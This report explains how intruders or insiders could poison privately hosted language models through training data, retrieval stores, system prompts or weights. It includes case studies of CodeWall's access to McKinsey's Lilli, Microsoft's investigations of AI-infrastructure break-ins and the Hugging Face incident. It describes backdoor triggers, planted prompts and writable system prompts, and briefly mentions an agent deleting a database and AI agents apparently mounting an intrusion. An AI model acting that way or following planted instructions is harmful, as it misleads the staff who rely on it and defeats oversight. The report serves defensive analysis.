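# Data poisoning of privately hosted AI models after an intrusion

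## What an intruder could change in a privately hosted model

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data an AI model learns from or looks up in order to change the model's outputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Much of the discussion today concerns the open web, where developers of large models collect training text.

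A privately hosted model is a language model that an organisation runs for its own staff or customers on systems it controls. The organisation may have trained the model itself or downloaded it. The model usually works with material that outsiders cannot edit, such as contracts, price lists, internal guidance and records of past decisions. An intruder, who gains access without permission, may be able to change this material, the model's instructions or the model itself. An insider who misuses access that the organisation granted may be able to do the same. The effect on the model's answers depends on which file or database the person changes.

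### How a private model produces an answer

A language model generates a probable continuation of the text it receives, one piece at a time. Its responses depend on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set during training. Organisations usually start with an existing model instead of training one from scratch. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

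Suppose a hypothetical manufacturer builds a purchasing assistant from common components. It fine-tunes a downloaded model on 20,000 question-and-answer pairs from its purchasing department so that the answers follow company rules. Each pair shifts the model's weights slightly, making the stored answer more likely when someone asks a similar question. After training, the model no longer uses the pairs, but their influence remains in the weights, spread across numbers that nobody can read as sentences.

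Prices and supplier records change too often for that treatment, so the company keeps them in a retrieval store, an indexed collection of 100,000 passages. The assistant looks up the relevant passages for each question, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The system converts every document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores these lists in a database. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and compares it with the stored lists. In the paper's notation, a retriever R picks from the store D the set D_q of the k documents most similar to the question q, and the generator G, the language model, produces the answer y = G(q, D_q). The purchasing assistant has k = 5, so the model receives five passages for each answer and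 none of the other 99,995.

The company also wrote a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It tells the assistant, for instance, to prefer suppliers with a current contract and to refer large payments to a manager. The company also saves conversations along with staff ratings, and every few months it adds well-rated answers to the fine-tuning set. A reply to "which supplier should we use for ball bearings?" therefore depends on the weights, the system prompt and five passages, and less visibly on which past answers staff rated highly.

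### Where a change goes in and how long it stays

| Part | Access a change needs | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | Write access to the dataset before a training run | When the company deploys the newly trained model | Until the company retrains from clean data or returns to an earlier model | A dataset that differs from earlier copies |
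| Saved conversations and ratings | Write access to the logs, or an ordinary user account | After the next training run that uses them | As for fine-tuning examples | Log entries with account and time |
| Weights | Write access to the model file, or to the place from which servers load it | When a server next loads the file | Until the company restores the original | A different file, but no readable text |
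| Retrieval store | Write access to the store, or to a folder that the system indexes | Once the index updates and a question brings the passage up | Until someone corrects both the source document and the index | A readable passage, and an edit history if the system keeps one |
| System prompt | Write access to a configuration file or database field | Usually in the next conversation | Until someone restores the text | Readable text, and earlier versions if the company keeps them |

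Most of these traces help only an organisation that prepared for them. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes, but a company can notice the change only if it recorded the old hash. A signed manifest is a list of files and their hashes, signed with a key so that the company can detect later changes to the list. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and who has changed it. The company can use it to determine whether a change was legitimate, which hashes don't show.

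Attacks through the two training routes take time to affect a model, and their effects can last. An intruder whom the company expels in March may still influence a model that it releases in June, and deleting the bad examples in July does not repair that model. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, also says in its July 2026 version that the behaviour may persist after the poisoned data are no longer accessible.

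By contrast, a passage planted in the retrieval store can take effect the same day, and anyone who opens it can read it. Removing it ends its influence on later answers unless answers it influenced are already in the training logs. One passage is 0.001% of the purchasing assistant's store, but if it is among the five that the model receives, it makes up a fifth of the reference material for that answer. One fine-tuning pair is 0.005% of its set, and the other 19,999 pairs also shape the weights. Only experiments can establish how many altered items an attack needs, but these proportions show why each route needs its own experiments.

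How an intruder gains access deserves as much attention as how the poisoning works. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a security firm's survey of threats to company language models, begins its description of knowledge-base poisoning with an attacker who gains write access, and lists valid accounts as a means of getting it. That step requires no specialist machine learning skill. The case of Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey, is relevant to poisoning because it also involved this kind of write access.

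Weights are harder to tamper with effectively. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish access to the training data, the weights, a fine-tuning service that accepts uploads, and the channels that distribute adapters, which are small add-on files that modify a model's behaviour. When they ran published attacks under uniform conditions, weight-editing methods that had succeeded on earlier models were much less effective on modern open ones. An intruder who can overwrite the weights file must still produce one that does what he wants. He could avoid editing by swapping in a model he has trained elsewhere, but the replacement must do ordinary work well enough to pass for the original.

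### Data poisoning in the strict sense, and its neighbours

Altering a system prompt or a weight file is not strictly data poisoning, because it does not change any data that the model learns from or retrieves. Definitions in the literature vary. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "data poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker alters only the training data and the victim then trains on them as usual, and "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over the resulting model. Li and colleagues exclude prompts and retrieved passages from their survey because neither changes the weights. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, includes both pre-trained models and the knowledge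 repositories from which systems retrieve.

For someone investigating a breach, the effect of a change matters more than whether it is called data poisoning. Suppose a company's purchasing assistant starts to recommend one bearings supplier. The cause could be altered fine-tuning pairs, a passage planted in the documents the assistant retrieves, an extra sentence in the system prompt or a replaced model file. Employees would see much the same reply in each case, but an investigator who examined only the training data would miss the last three causes.

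MITRE lists these possibilities separately and gives each a maturity label. The highest label, "realized", means that attackers have used the technique in real incidents. The next label down is "demonstrated".

| ATLAS technique | What the adversary changes | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Training examples, labels or feedback | Realized |
| Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | The model file or components bundled with it | Realized |
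| Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | The weights, directly or through further training | Demonstrated |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003) | Templates or built-in instructions that assemble the model's input | Demonstrated |
| RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Content that a RAG system indexes | Demonstrated |
| False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) | A passage, part of which imitates a separate retrieved document | Demonstrated |
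| Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059) | Part of a dataset, to make it less useful and less trusted | Demonstrated |

The entry on prompt construction, dated 31 July 2026, covers changes that fall between the weights and the system prompt. Some model formats store templates and instructions in the same file as the weights. An intruder who changes these can insert hidden instructions into every conversation without altering the weights, so a check that compares only the weights would miss the change.

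The two "realized" labels are limited evidence that intruders have poisoned models. Manipulate AI Model covers both poisoning the weights and hiding malicious code in a model file, but only the latter has a "realized" label of its own. For training data, NIST lists three documented attacks outside the laboratory. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. In the third attack, someone submitted variants of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal would misclassify it. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them, so the attackers didn't have to break in. The closest equivalent in the purchasing assistant is the loop of saved conversations and ratings.

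Real cases of poisoned retrieval stores are even rarer. Intrinsec collected 20 real incidents across all its threat categories and filed none under knowledge-base poisoning, for which it lists only research such as PoisonedRAG, an experiment with planted documents. This is weak evidence that intruders have preferred other things, such as stealing credentials or computing time. A company can notice a stolen key or a huge cloud bill, but a passage that subtly favours one supplier may never be noticed or reported.

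### The intruder and the author of a web page

An attacker can influence models in general without breaching any system. Hershkovitz argues that they may only need to place corrupted material where future systems are likely to take it in, which makes poisoning easier for states, criminals, competitors and people with few resources. MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* describes one version, in which an adversary releases a new or adapted dataset containing poisoned data, which later enters a victim's system through the supply chain.

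An attacker who publishes poisoned text for developers to collect may reach many models at once. But he does not know whether a developer will collect his text, whether a filter will discard it or which model will be trained on it, and he may wait a long time to find out. An intruder in a private system reaches fewer models but can target them more precisely, because he can see what the fine-tuning set looks like, which documents the store holds and perhaps what employees ask. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over the training process. Write access to a private training pipeline gives an intruder much of that control.

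An intruder with write access can also delete text, which an attacker cannot do to a developer's copy of the web by publishing new pages. He could, for example, remove the passage that records a supplier's failed safety inspection without replacing it. Fendley and colleagues found that almost all the research deals with inserting or substituting text, and they call poisoning by deletion understudied. This gap is serious for private systems because a search for suspicious passages cannot reveal a deletion, though comparing the data with an earlier inventory can.

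Some attacks fall between poisoning data on the public web and breaking into the organisation's systems. MITRE D3FEND's *Data* points to outside labelling services, which organisations often hire when they create a private dataset. An adversary who alters the labels there poisons the data before the organisation receives them. Similarly, an organisation may itself download and install an infected adapter from a sharing platform. Neither attack leaves any sign of a breach on the organisation's own systems.

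Published threat models do not always fit an intruder well. Arzanipour and colleagues classify adversaries by how much of the model's internals they can access and how much they know about the underlying data. They call anyone with internal access an insider, even if the organisation never employed them. Neither measure covers write access. An intruder who has stolen an editor's account for the document system may know nothing about the embeddings or the weights and still be able to change what the purchasing assistant reads.

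### Damage, bias and backdoors

NIST groups poisoning attacks by their effect. Availability poisoning degrades all of a model's output until the model is of little use. Targeted poisoning changes its output in a small number of chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to behave in a certain way only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. These categories come from work on classifiers, which sort images or emails under fixed labels. They need some adjustment for a model that writes text, because the attacker alters an answer instead of a label.

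In the purchasing assistant, availability poisoning would produce muddled answers about everything, and staff would complain within days. NIST notes that standard performance measures usually reveal this kind of attack. They are much less useful for detecting the other two. If the company tests every new version on 500 questions, five of which concern bearings, an attack that changes all five answers from correct ones to the attacker's supplier lowers the overall score by one percentage point. A busy team could attribute that drop to ordinary variation between training runs. Yet the attack success rate, the share of targeted test cases in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted, is 100%. Fendley and colleagues treat this as a separate measure from clean performance, the quality of the model's output on everything else, and an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed needs both to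 be high.

The same 500 questions might not reveal a backdoor. If the assistant approves an invoice only when it contains a certain phrase, and no test invoice contains that phrase, the test score may not change. According to Li and colleagues, researchers have moved on from single-word triggers to long templates, themes and cues that carry over from one language to another, and a trigger is now better understood as a class of conditions. When a whole theme can serve as the trigger, a backdoor is hard to distinguish from targeted poisoning. In practice, though, employees will run into a bias about bearings during normal work, whereas a backdoor with a rare trigger may have no effect until the attacker uses it. Hershkovitz calls this dormant poisoning and worries about manipulations placed long before a crisis.

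A poisoned passage in a retrieval store affects only the answers it is retrieved for. A passage about bearings does not affect an answer about paint, because the retriever would not select it. The intruder can therefore target one topic without having to work to preserve the model's behaviour on others.

### What an attacker might want

An intruder's most straightforward aim would be to change what the model recommends. A supplier, or someone paid by one, might want the purchasing assistant to name that supplier first when an employee asks about bearings. The reply need not contain anything false, since it can leave out the cheaper rival. Intrinsec reports that Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" links and buttons on websites. The prompts tried to make a visitor's assistant remember the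 company as a trusted source or recommend it first. This is good evidence that the motive is common, but these companies did not break into any systems, so the finding does not show that anyone has pursued this aim through an intrusion.

A second possible aim is to obtain a payment. An employee asks whether an invoice matches the contract, and the assistant wrongly confirms that it does. This helps the attacker less if a clerk also compares the documents, because the clerk may notice the mismatch. If the company lets the assistant release money on its own through its payment system, there is no further check before the money is sent.

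The attacker may also want the model to dismiss an alert. For example, a supplier's bank details change shortly before a large transfer and the accounting software flags the change, but the assistant calls it routine when asked whether it matters. NIST reports a related idea from research on industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on data from daily operation. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining could teach the detector to ignore the real attack later. This may be the hardest of the three aims to notice, because when it succeeds, no one responds to the warning signs.

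### Poisoned data and bad data

Most wrong answers from a private model will have more ordinary causes than an intruder. The store may hold last year's price list alongside this year's. The 20,000 pairs may cover a decade in which one buyer sent every order for bearings to the same firm out of habit, and a model trained on them would favour that firm much as a poisoned one would. Li and colleagues found in their tests that even entirely benign fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

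Unlike these other flaws, poisoning is deliberate, but the text alone doesn't reveal intent. The buyer's habit and the intruder's forgery could produce the same pair, word for word. Inspecting the pair can show that it is wrong or one-sided, but determining whether it was forged requires provenance: who added it, when, from which account, and whether that person remembers doing so. Hashes and signed manifests help with part of this because they can show that a file changed after the company signed it, but they don't detect mistakes or poison already in the file when it was signed.

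## McKinsey's Lilli: write access to an internal assistant

McKinsey launched Lilli, its internal assistant, in 2023. Consultants use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare work for clients. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published by the security firm CodeWall on 9 March 2026, reports that McKinsey's staff of about 43,000 send Lilli more than 500,000 prompts a month. CodeWall says that within two hours its hacking software gained "full read and write access to the entire production database", meaning the live database that users depend on.

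The software was an AI agent, a language model that can send web requests and choose its next step based on the results. It started with McKinsey's domain name and no password. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told the trade publication The Stack that the run cost $20 in model usage. He had asked a model to suggest prominent organisations that publish rules for outside security researchers, and McKinsey was among its suggestions.

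### An ordinary web flaw

Lilli had more than 200 endpoints, the web addresses that software sends requests to, and anyone on the internet could read their documentation. Twenty-two of the endpoints did not require a login, and one of these wrote users' searches to the database.

To save a search, an application sends the database a command in a language called SQL. If the application pastes a user's text straight into the command, the database may treat part of that text as a command. This flaw, called SQL injection, is among the oldest in web security, and developers normally prevent it by sending the user's text separately. Lilli's developers did this for the values in each request but pasted the field names, which label the values, straight into the command. The database's error messages repeated the field names and, over fifteen attempts, revealed more and more of the command's structure,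 until the database returned live data. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

The agent found the flaw on 28 February. CodeWall says it emailed McKinsey on 1 March, and that the next day McKinsey closed the open endpoints, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. But a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the warning came at the end of February and that the firm fixed the problem within hours (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*).

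McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability on 11 March. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), the firm said that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, had found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement did not mention system prompts or write access.

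### What an intruder could have changed

CodeWall's headline claim covers the whole production database, but its more detailed claims differ from one store to another.

| Store | What CodeWall reports | What it says about changing the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million, in plain text | Only the general claim about the database |
| User accounts | 57,000 | Only the general claim about the database |
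| Files | 728,000, with sensitive names and download addresses | No specific claim |
| System prompts | In the database that the agent reached | An attacker could have rewritten them |
| Prompts and model configurations, counted together | 95 configurations across 12 model types | No specific claim about the 95 |
| Passages for retrieval | 3.68 million, with the storage locations of files | No specific claim; it describes them as readable |
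| Collections of embeddings held with OpenAI | More than 266,000 | No specific claim |

The system prompts are the only part of Lilli's AI system that CodeWall explicitly says could be rewritten. CodeWall says the 3.68 million passages were "sitting in a database anyone could read", but not whether this was the production database. If it was, CodeWall's general claim of write access would cover the passages too, and an intruder could have poisoned data in the strict sense.

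Later accounts have also changed what the number 95 refers to. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, wrote of "95 writable system prompts" in a comment that The Stack quoted. Jon Iwry used the same phrase in *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), a commentary from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab. CodeWall's count combines prompts with model configurations and appears under the heading "Beyond the Database". Its post therefore supports the claim that some prompts were writable, but doesn't establish how many.

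CodeWall does not claim to have reached the weights or any training data. The configurations included details of fine-tuned models, so McKinsey evidently had some, but knowing that a model exists is not enough to retrain or replace it.

### Why the prompts mattered more than the messages

Anyone who copied the chat messages could have learned what consultants were discussing about strategy, finances and acquisitions. That would be a serious loss of confidentiality, but it would not change Lilli's answers, whereas editing a system prompt could.

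CodeWall's examples for Lilli include skewed financial models and risk assessments, which consultants would tend to trust because they came from the firm's own tool. An intruder might also have removed restrictions on what Lilli disclosed, or instructed it to put confidential details into text that consultants would later paste into client documents. Lilli handled 500,000 prompts a month, or about 16,000 a day, and an instruction common to the whole platform would have affected all of them. The 95 configurations suggest that different parts of Lilli may have had different instructions, in which case a single edit would have affected fewer prompts.

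A planted passage would have had more obstacles to pass than an altered system prompt, which the model receives without any search. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, described Lilli's retrieval to The Stack in early 2025. The system searched by meaning and by keyword, a second model reordered the results, and a further check tested their relevance. A false passage would have had to get through all three steps to affect an answer. Lilli's answers also cited the underlying documents, so a consultant who opened one might have found that it did not support the answer. CodeWall says that Lilli's prompts also controlled how it cited sources.

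Keeping prompts in an ordinary database lets an administrator correct an assistant's instructions immediately, without a new software release. An intruder with write access can change them just as easily. According to CodeWall, one database command inside one web request would have been enough to change Lilli's. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian notes that such a change could escape the controls that companies apply to software releases. Changes to Lilli's code would normally need a colleague's approval, but an edit to a database field may need only the right permission.

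Rai called the underlying faults "classic" application security failures that happened to reach an AI system, and Kiledjian largely agrees. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the consequences as new, because a familiar database flaw could alter an assistant's behaviour for thousands of people.

A company can keep prompts in a database without making them this easy to change, because most database software lets it grant permissions table by table. An endpoint that records searches needs permission to add rows to one table, but not to edit the assistant's instructions. If CodeWall's report is right, the database account behind Lilli's endpoint could do both. Separate permissions could have prevented an attacker from changing the prompts through the injection flaw, although the flaw itself would have remained.

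Iwry recommends version histories, integrity checks and audit trails for prompts and retrieved material, and a way to reverse unauthorised changes. A signed manifest could serve as the integrity check if the signing key is stored where the database account cannot reach it. He also wants investigators to ask after a breach whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether the firm needs to recheck the model's outputs. McKinsey did not address either question in its public statement.

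### How much CodeWall demonstrated

Nobody has reported an altered answer from Lilli. NHI Management Group points out that CodeWall does not say it changed any prompt, and CodeWall describes only what an attacker "could have" done. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1412* because of the reported unauthorised access to a live system, which doesn't imply that anyone tampered with the assistant.

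CodeWall has not published a demonstration of the write access either, such as a harmless test record that its agent added and then removed. An injection flaw lets an attacker run only the commands that the database accepts by that route and that the application's account has permission to run. Kiledjian finds the flaw credible and the danger to the prompts real, but sees too little technical detail to support the claim of full read and write access within two hours.

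He also objects that CodeWall blurs what its agent could reach, what it read and what it copied. A database query can count 46.5 million messages in a table without returning any of them, and CodeWall does not explain how it obtained its totals. It does say that it received live data, including an employee identifier, and that it limited its access to what was needed to confirm the flaws and their scope. The person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the exposed list of 728,000 files contained only names, and that the files themselves were stored elsewhere and "never at risk".

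These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. CodeWall emphasises what an attacker could have reached, while McKinsey's denial concerns access to client information. An agent could read an employee identifier and count the messages without opening a client's document. Neither account establishes whether anyone had edited a prompt before CodeWall gained access.

CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail" is too strong. CodeWall is right that software that watches for changed files on a server could miss an edit inside a database, but Kiledjian points out that detection depends on the victim's audit logs, version records and monitoring for unusual activity. A database with suitable logging would record the command that changed the prompt, and an older backup would still hold the previous wording. CodeWall does not say what logging McKinsey had. McKinsey has not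 said which records its investigators examined, so outsiders cannot judge how far to trust the finding of "no evidence".

CodeWall has a commercial interest in the story because it sells automated security testing, and its post ends with an invitation to prospective customers. Price told the Financial Times that he was the company's only employee. That interest is a good reason to discount the post's more dramatic language and to want support for its totals, but a weaker reason to doubt the flaw itself, which McKinsey confirmed. Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to correct plain errors, but allowing CodeWall to publish the totals doesn't mean McKinsey vouched for them.

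Whether CodeWall had permission is also unsettled. Price regards McKinsey's disclosure policy as explicit authorisation to test within its guidelines. Kiledjian answers that such a policy does not automatically cover searching a production database, and says he found no confirmation that Lilli was in scope. CodeWall reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, so its post is evidence of an opportunity for criminals but gives little indication of what they would do with it.

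### The reports on BCG and Bain

After the McKinsey post, CodeWall gave its agent data on the response and asked which organisations were likely to have similar problems. The agent flagged Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and later Bain. CodeWall found serious flaws at both and describes the series as "three for three". The result doesn't show how common such flaws are among companies, because CodeWall chose the firms for their resemblance to McKinsey.

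CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* appeared on 31 March. The agent found an endpoint on the public internet that accepted database queries without a login, so this time it didn't need an injection flaw. The data warehouse held 3.17 trillion rows, including job histories, pay, purchases and data on possible acquisitions. CodeWall says the endpoint's account had full write privileges, so an intruder could have changed the figures BCG bases its advice on.

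The warehouse also held a trial project that used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to research and classify more than 26,000 companies. CodeWall does not describe an assistant like Lilli there, or any exposed system prompts. The danger at BCG was therefore mainly that an intruder could alter data that a model or a human analyst would later use. CodeWall does not report that anyone altered the data.

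BCG fixed the flaw on 14 March, two days after CodeWall's first notice. It gave feedback on drafts of the post but declined to comment in it. According to Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group* (2026), a summary of a later Financial Times report, BCG replied that the problem affected only an isolated warehouse of anonymised public data. The summary contains at least one error, a disclosure date in 2023, so its paraphrase of BCG may also be inaccurate. The reply is also hard to reconcile with CodeWall's description of commercially licensed data and the names of 399 BCG employees linked to client cases. Even if BCG is right, an altered copy of public data can still mislead the firm's analysts.

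CodeWall's report on Bain, *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, followed on 13 April. It concerns Pyxis, a platform with a chatbot for analysing consumer spending. The agent found a working username and password in code that the website sent to every visitor's browser, and got in within 18 minutes. It then found an injection flaw, which led to an account with read and write access across 11 databases. CodeWall also reports finding 9,989 conversations with the chatbot.

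Pyxis's system prompt was 18,621 characters long, and any logged-in user could read it through data attached to conversations. CodeWall does not say that an intruder could have changed the prompt, or whether it was in one of the 11 writable databases, so its claim about prompts is weaker for Bain than for McKinsey. CodeWall does say that an intruder at Bain could have created new accounts and kept access after the leaked password was changed, a danger it does not report for Lilli. Continued access would help someone who wanted to alter data gradually.

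CodeWall notified Bain on 17 March and says Bain had fixed everything by 19 March. Bain brought in outside specialists and added protections, according to AI Directory's *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code*, another summary of the Financial Times's coverage. Bain disputed CodeWall's description of the platform and the scale of the problem. According to Rankiteo's version, Bain also said that Pyxis runs separately from its core client systems and stores no proprietary data.

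## What intruders in AI systems have been seen to do

CodeWall described what an intruder could have done to Lilli. In the best-documented hostile intrusions into AI systems, investigators found that the intruders stole passwords and computing power, but nobody has reported that they altered a model's answers.

### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

In August 2026, Microsoft described attacks on three programs that companies run alongside their language models. LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards applications' requests to a model provider, so it holds the keys to the provider's paid service. RAGFlow processes documents and runs retrieval-augmented generation. Kestra runs sequences of automated tasks that connect other systems. In each case, Microsoft thinks the intruder probably got in through a flaw in software that the victim had left open to the internet.

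| System | What the intruder sought | What the intruder changed |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Provider keys, the gateway's master key, the database login, and records of models and user keys | Installed software to mine cryptocurrency, deleted rival miners' scheduled tasks, and added a login key for later use |
| RAGFlow | Provider keys that administrators entered after the break-in | Hid code in the application, altered its start-up files, and added a login key |
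| Kestra | Passwords and keys in the settings of neighbouring programs | Ran a malicious workflow, installed mining software, and saved stolen data in Kestra's own storage |

The LiteLLM intruder first read the settings the gateway received at startup, which included the login for its database. The intruder then used that login to copy the tables of model configurations and access keys. The configurations determine which model receives each request, so someone who could edit them might redirect a company's questions to a model of their own, but Microsoft reports only that the intruder copied the records.

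The RAGFlow case came closest to poisoning. The intruder got the server to fetch an outside web address, and several days later ran code on the server. That code found the application's files, added a hidden file and changed the start-up sequence so that the file would load with the service. Whenever an administrator then added a model provider, the hidden code could copy the new key and send it out. It suppressed its own errors so that the settings page would keep working.

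The intruder had altered an application that also selects passages for a language model. Microsoft observed that the purpose was to steal keys, and it reports no altered documents or answers. But someone with the same access might have changed how the application selected passages. Inspecting the documents alone would not have revealed the hidden code. The company would have had to compare the application's files with a clean copy.

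Microsoft concludes that the intruders had similar aims: credentials, lasting access and computing power that they could turn into money. This conclusion fits the three cases as a group better than each one individually, since Microsoft saw no mining software at RAGFlow. Almost any criminal can use stolen keys and computing time from any company, but biased advice about bearings is worth money only to someone with an interest in the purchases of the company that receives it. We can therefore learn more from these cases about opportunists who search the internet for exposed servers than about a competitor or a state with a particular target.

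Microsoft's monitoring also detected some actions better than others. It recorded which programs started, which files changed and which outside addresses the servers contacted, so a mining program was easy to see. But Microsoft could not tell which flaw had let the RAGFlow intruder run code, because those steps took place inside the application's process. An intruder who edited a passage through the application's normal interface might be just as hard to detect.

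### What Hugging Face checked for tampering

Hugging Face runs a website where people share models, datasets and small hosted applications. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion that began with a malicious dataset. The intruder used the dataset to exploit two flaws in the company's processing software and run code on one of its servers. The intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal server clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later concluded that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack.

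The attack used a dataset to get in by exploiting the software that opened it. This was not data poisoning, because the attack did not depend on any model learning from the dataset's contents.

Hugging Face said the intruder had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data. It had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It made a stronger claim about the software it builds and distributes, describing its container images and published packages as "verified clean".

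Hugging Face did not say how it verified its packages. It could have compared their hashes with hashes recorded before the intrusion, if the intruder could not have changed those records, or it could have rebuilt the packages from trusted source code.

The strength of a "no evidence" finding depends on where the investigators looked. If a log recorded every change to a model and the intruder could not edit the log, finding no suspicious changes in it would be almost as reassuring as a comparison of hashes. The finding would mean much less if the log recorded only who signed in. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events and to separate real damage from decoys, but it did not say whether those events included every possible change to a public model.

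The weaker wording may reflect the difficulty of telling an intruder's changes from legitimate ones. Hugging Face builds its own packages, but its users upload the models and datasets and often have good reasons to change them, and a hash does not show who made a change. A company that downloaded a model before the intrusion can do its own check by comparing its copy's hash with that of the same version on the site.

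Neither statement covers the internal datasets the intruder reached, which are the closest equivalent to a private company's training data. Hugging Face did not say whether the intruder could have edited them or whether anyone compared them with earlier copies. A company in that position would need to answer both questions before training on the data again.

For its investigation, Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights. The company advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. A copy should be stored where an intruder cannot reach it, because investigators may otherwise rely on a model that the intruder could have altered.

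### How many cases are known

Some employees, including at ByteDance and xAI, have tampered with AI systems they had legitimate access to. Confirmed poisoning by outside intruders is much harder to find. Intrinsec's atlas lists 20 real incidents up to the end of July 2026, but none under knowledge-base poisoning, which has only two research entries. The largest groups of incidents are software supply chain attacks (four), misuse of AI agents (three) and theft of computing power (three).

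Intrinsec uses "real incident" loosely. Its 20 incidents include a coding agent that deleted a company's database while trying to fix a problem, a fault that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and an experiment by the security firm Air.Security, none of which was a hostile intrusion. Intrinsec also classifies the planted recommendations that Microsoft found, described below, as prompt injection, which means putting instructions into material a model reads so that the model follows them. The instructions Microsoft found were meant to stay in an assistant's memory and affect later answers. If saved memories count as data that a model retrieves, the atlas does contain a real case of attempted poisoning, though it didn't involve a break-in.

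Some of the best evidence about what intruders want comes from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attacks. Intrinsec cites a Pillar Security honeypot that imitated exposed AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in about 40 days. Pillar traced a business that found exposed systems, tested them and resold access. This is strong evidence of a market for stolen computing power, but it provides little evidence about poisoning, because no staff act on a decoy's answers and an intruder would gain nothing by changing them.

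Specialists who deal with attacks also know of few cases. In CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says that most examples are still demonstrations. Patrick Fussell, who leads simulated attacks at IBM X-Force, sees more concern in academic studies than in public incident reports, but he thinks an intruder inside a company could make small changes to its model's training process.

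Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike disagrees. He told CSO Online that his company has caught data poisoning in real attacks. In his example, an attacker expected an analyst to paste a suspicious script into an AI tool and ask what it did, so the attacker hid a line in the script telling the AI there was nothing to see. This was a real attempt to mislead a model, but it is better described as prompt injection, because it did not alter training data or a stored document and would affect only the conversation in which someone pasted the script.

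### The survey that found poisoning at one company in four

One survey figure contradicts this. IO (2025), a firm that sells compliance software, announced that 26% of organisations in the UK and US had "fallen victim to AI data poisoning" in the past year. The research company Censuswide surveyed 3,001 cybersecurity and information security managers for IO between 23 July and 7 August 2025. If each manager represented a different organisation, 26% would be about 780 organisations.

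*The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) gives the full results and the survey question, which asked which types of security incident the respondent's business had "experienced in the last 12 months, if any". The question did not define data poisoning, cover how the company discovered it or separate successful attacks from attempts. A manager could have chosen data poisoning because a chatbot gave strange answers after reading an outdated manual. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning calls such accidental errors "pollution" in his interview with CSO Online, and IO's question did not require managers to separate them from deliberate poisoning.

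IO's announcement changed "experienced" to "fallen victim" and described hackers who corrupt the data that trains AI systems. A company could be a victim in this sense only if its AI learned from corrupted data. Yet 79% of respondents said they used AI, machine learning or blockchain for security, and many of those may have bought a finished product. If all the victims were in this group, a third of it would have suffered poisoning.

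Other answers in the survey are also hard to believe. Muncaster reports that 71% of organisations had received a data protection fine in the past year, which would be about 2,130 of the 3,001. In the previous year's survey, 0% reported receiving no fine. The share that named having too many separate technology tools as a challenge rose from 1% to 35% in a year. Such jumps suggest that the questions, the sample or the way people answered had changed, or that many respondents answered without much thought.

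The ranking of incidents is also odd. More managers reported poisoning (26%) than ransomware (19%), and almost as many as reported phishing (30%). Victims can hardly miss ransomware, because it locks their files and the attackers demand money. Poisoning is much easier to miss, so it would have to be far more common than ransomware for more managers to notice it.

The difficulty of detecting poisoning also does not explain why so few public cases match the survey, because IO's figure counts only incidents that managers believed they knew about. If one in a hundred of those 780 companies had published an account, there would be about eight cases to examine. Companies do keep incidents private, and a survey can uncover some of them, but this one includes no details that anyone could use to confirm a case.

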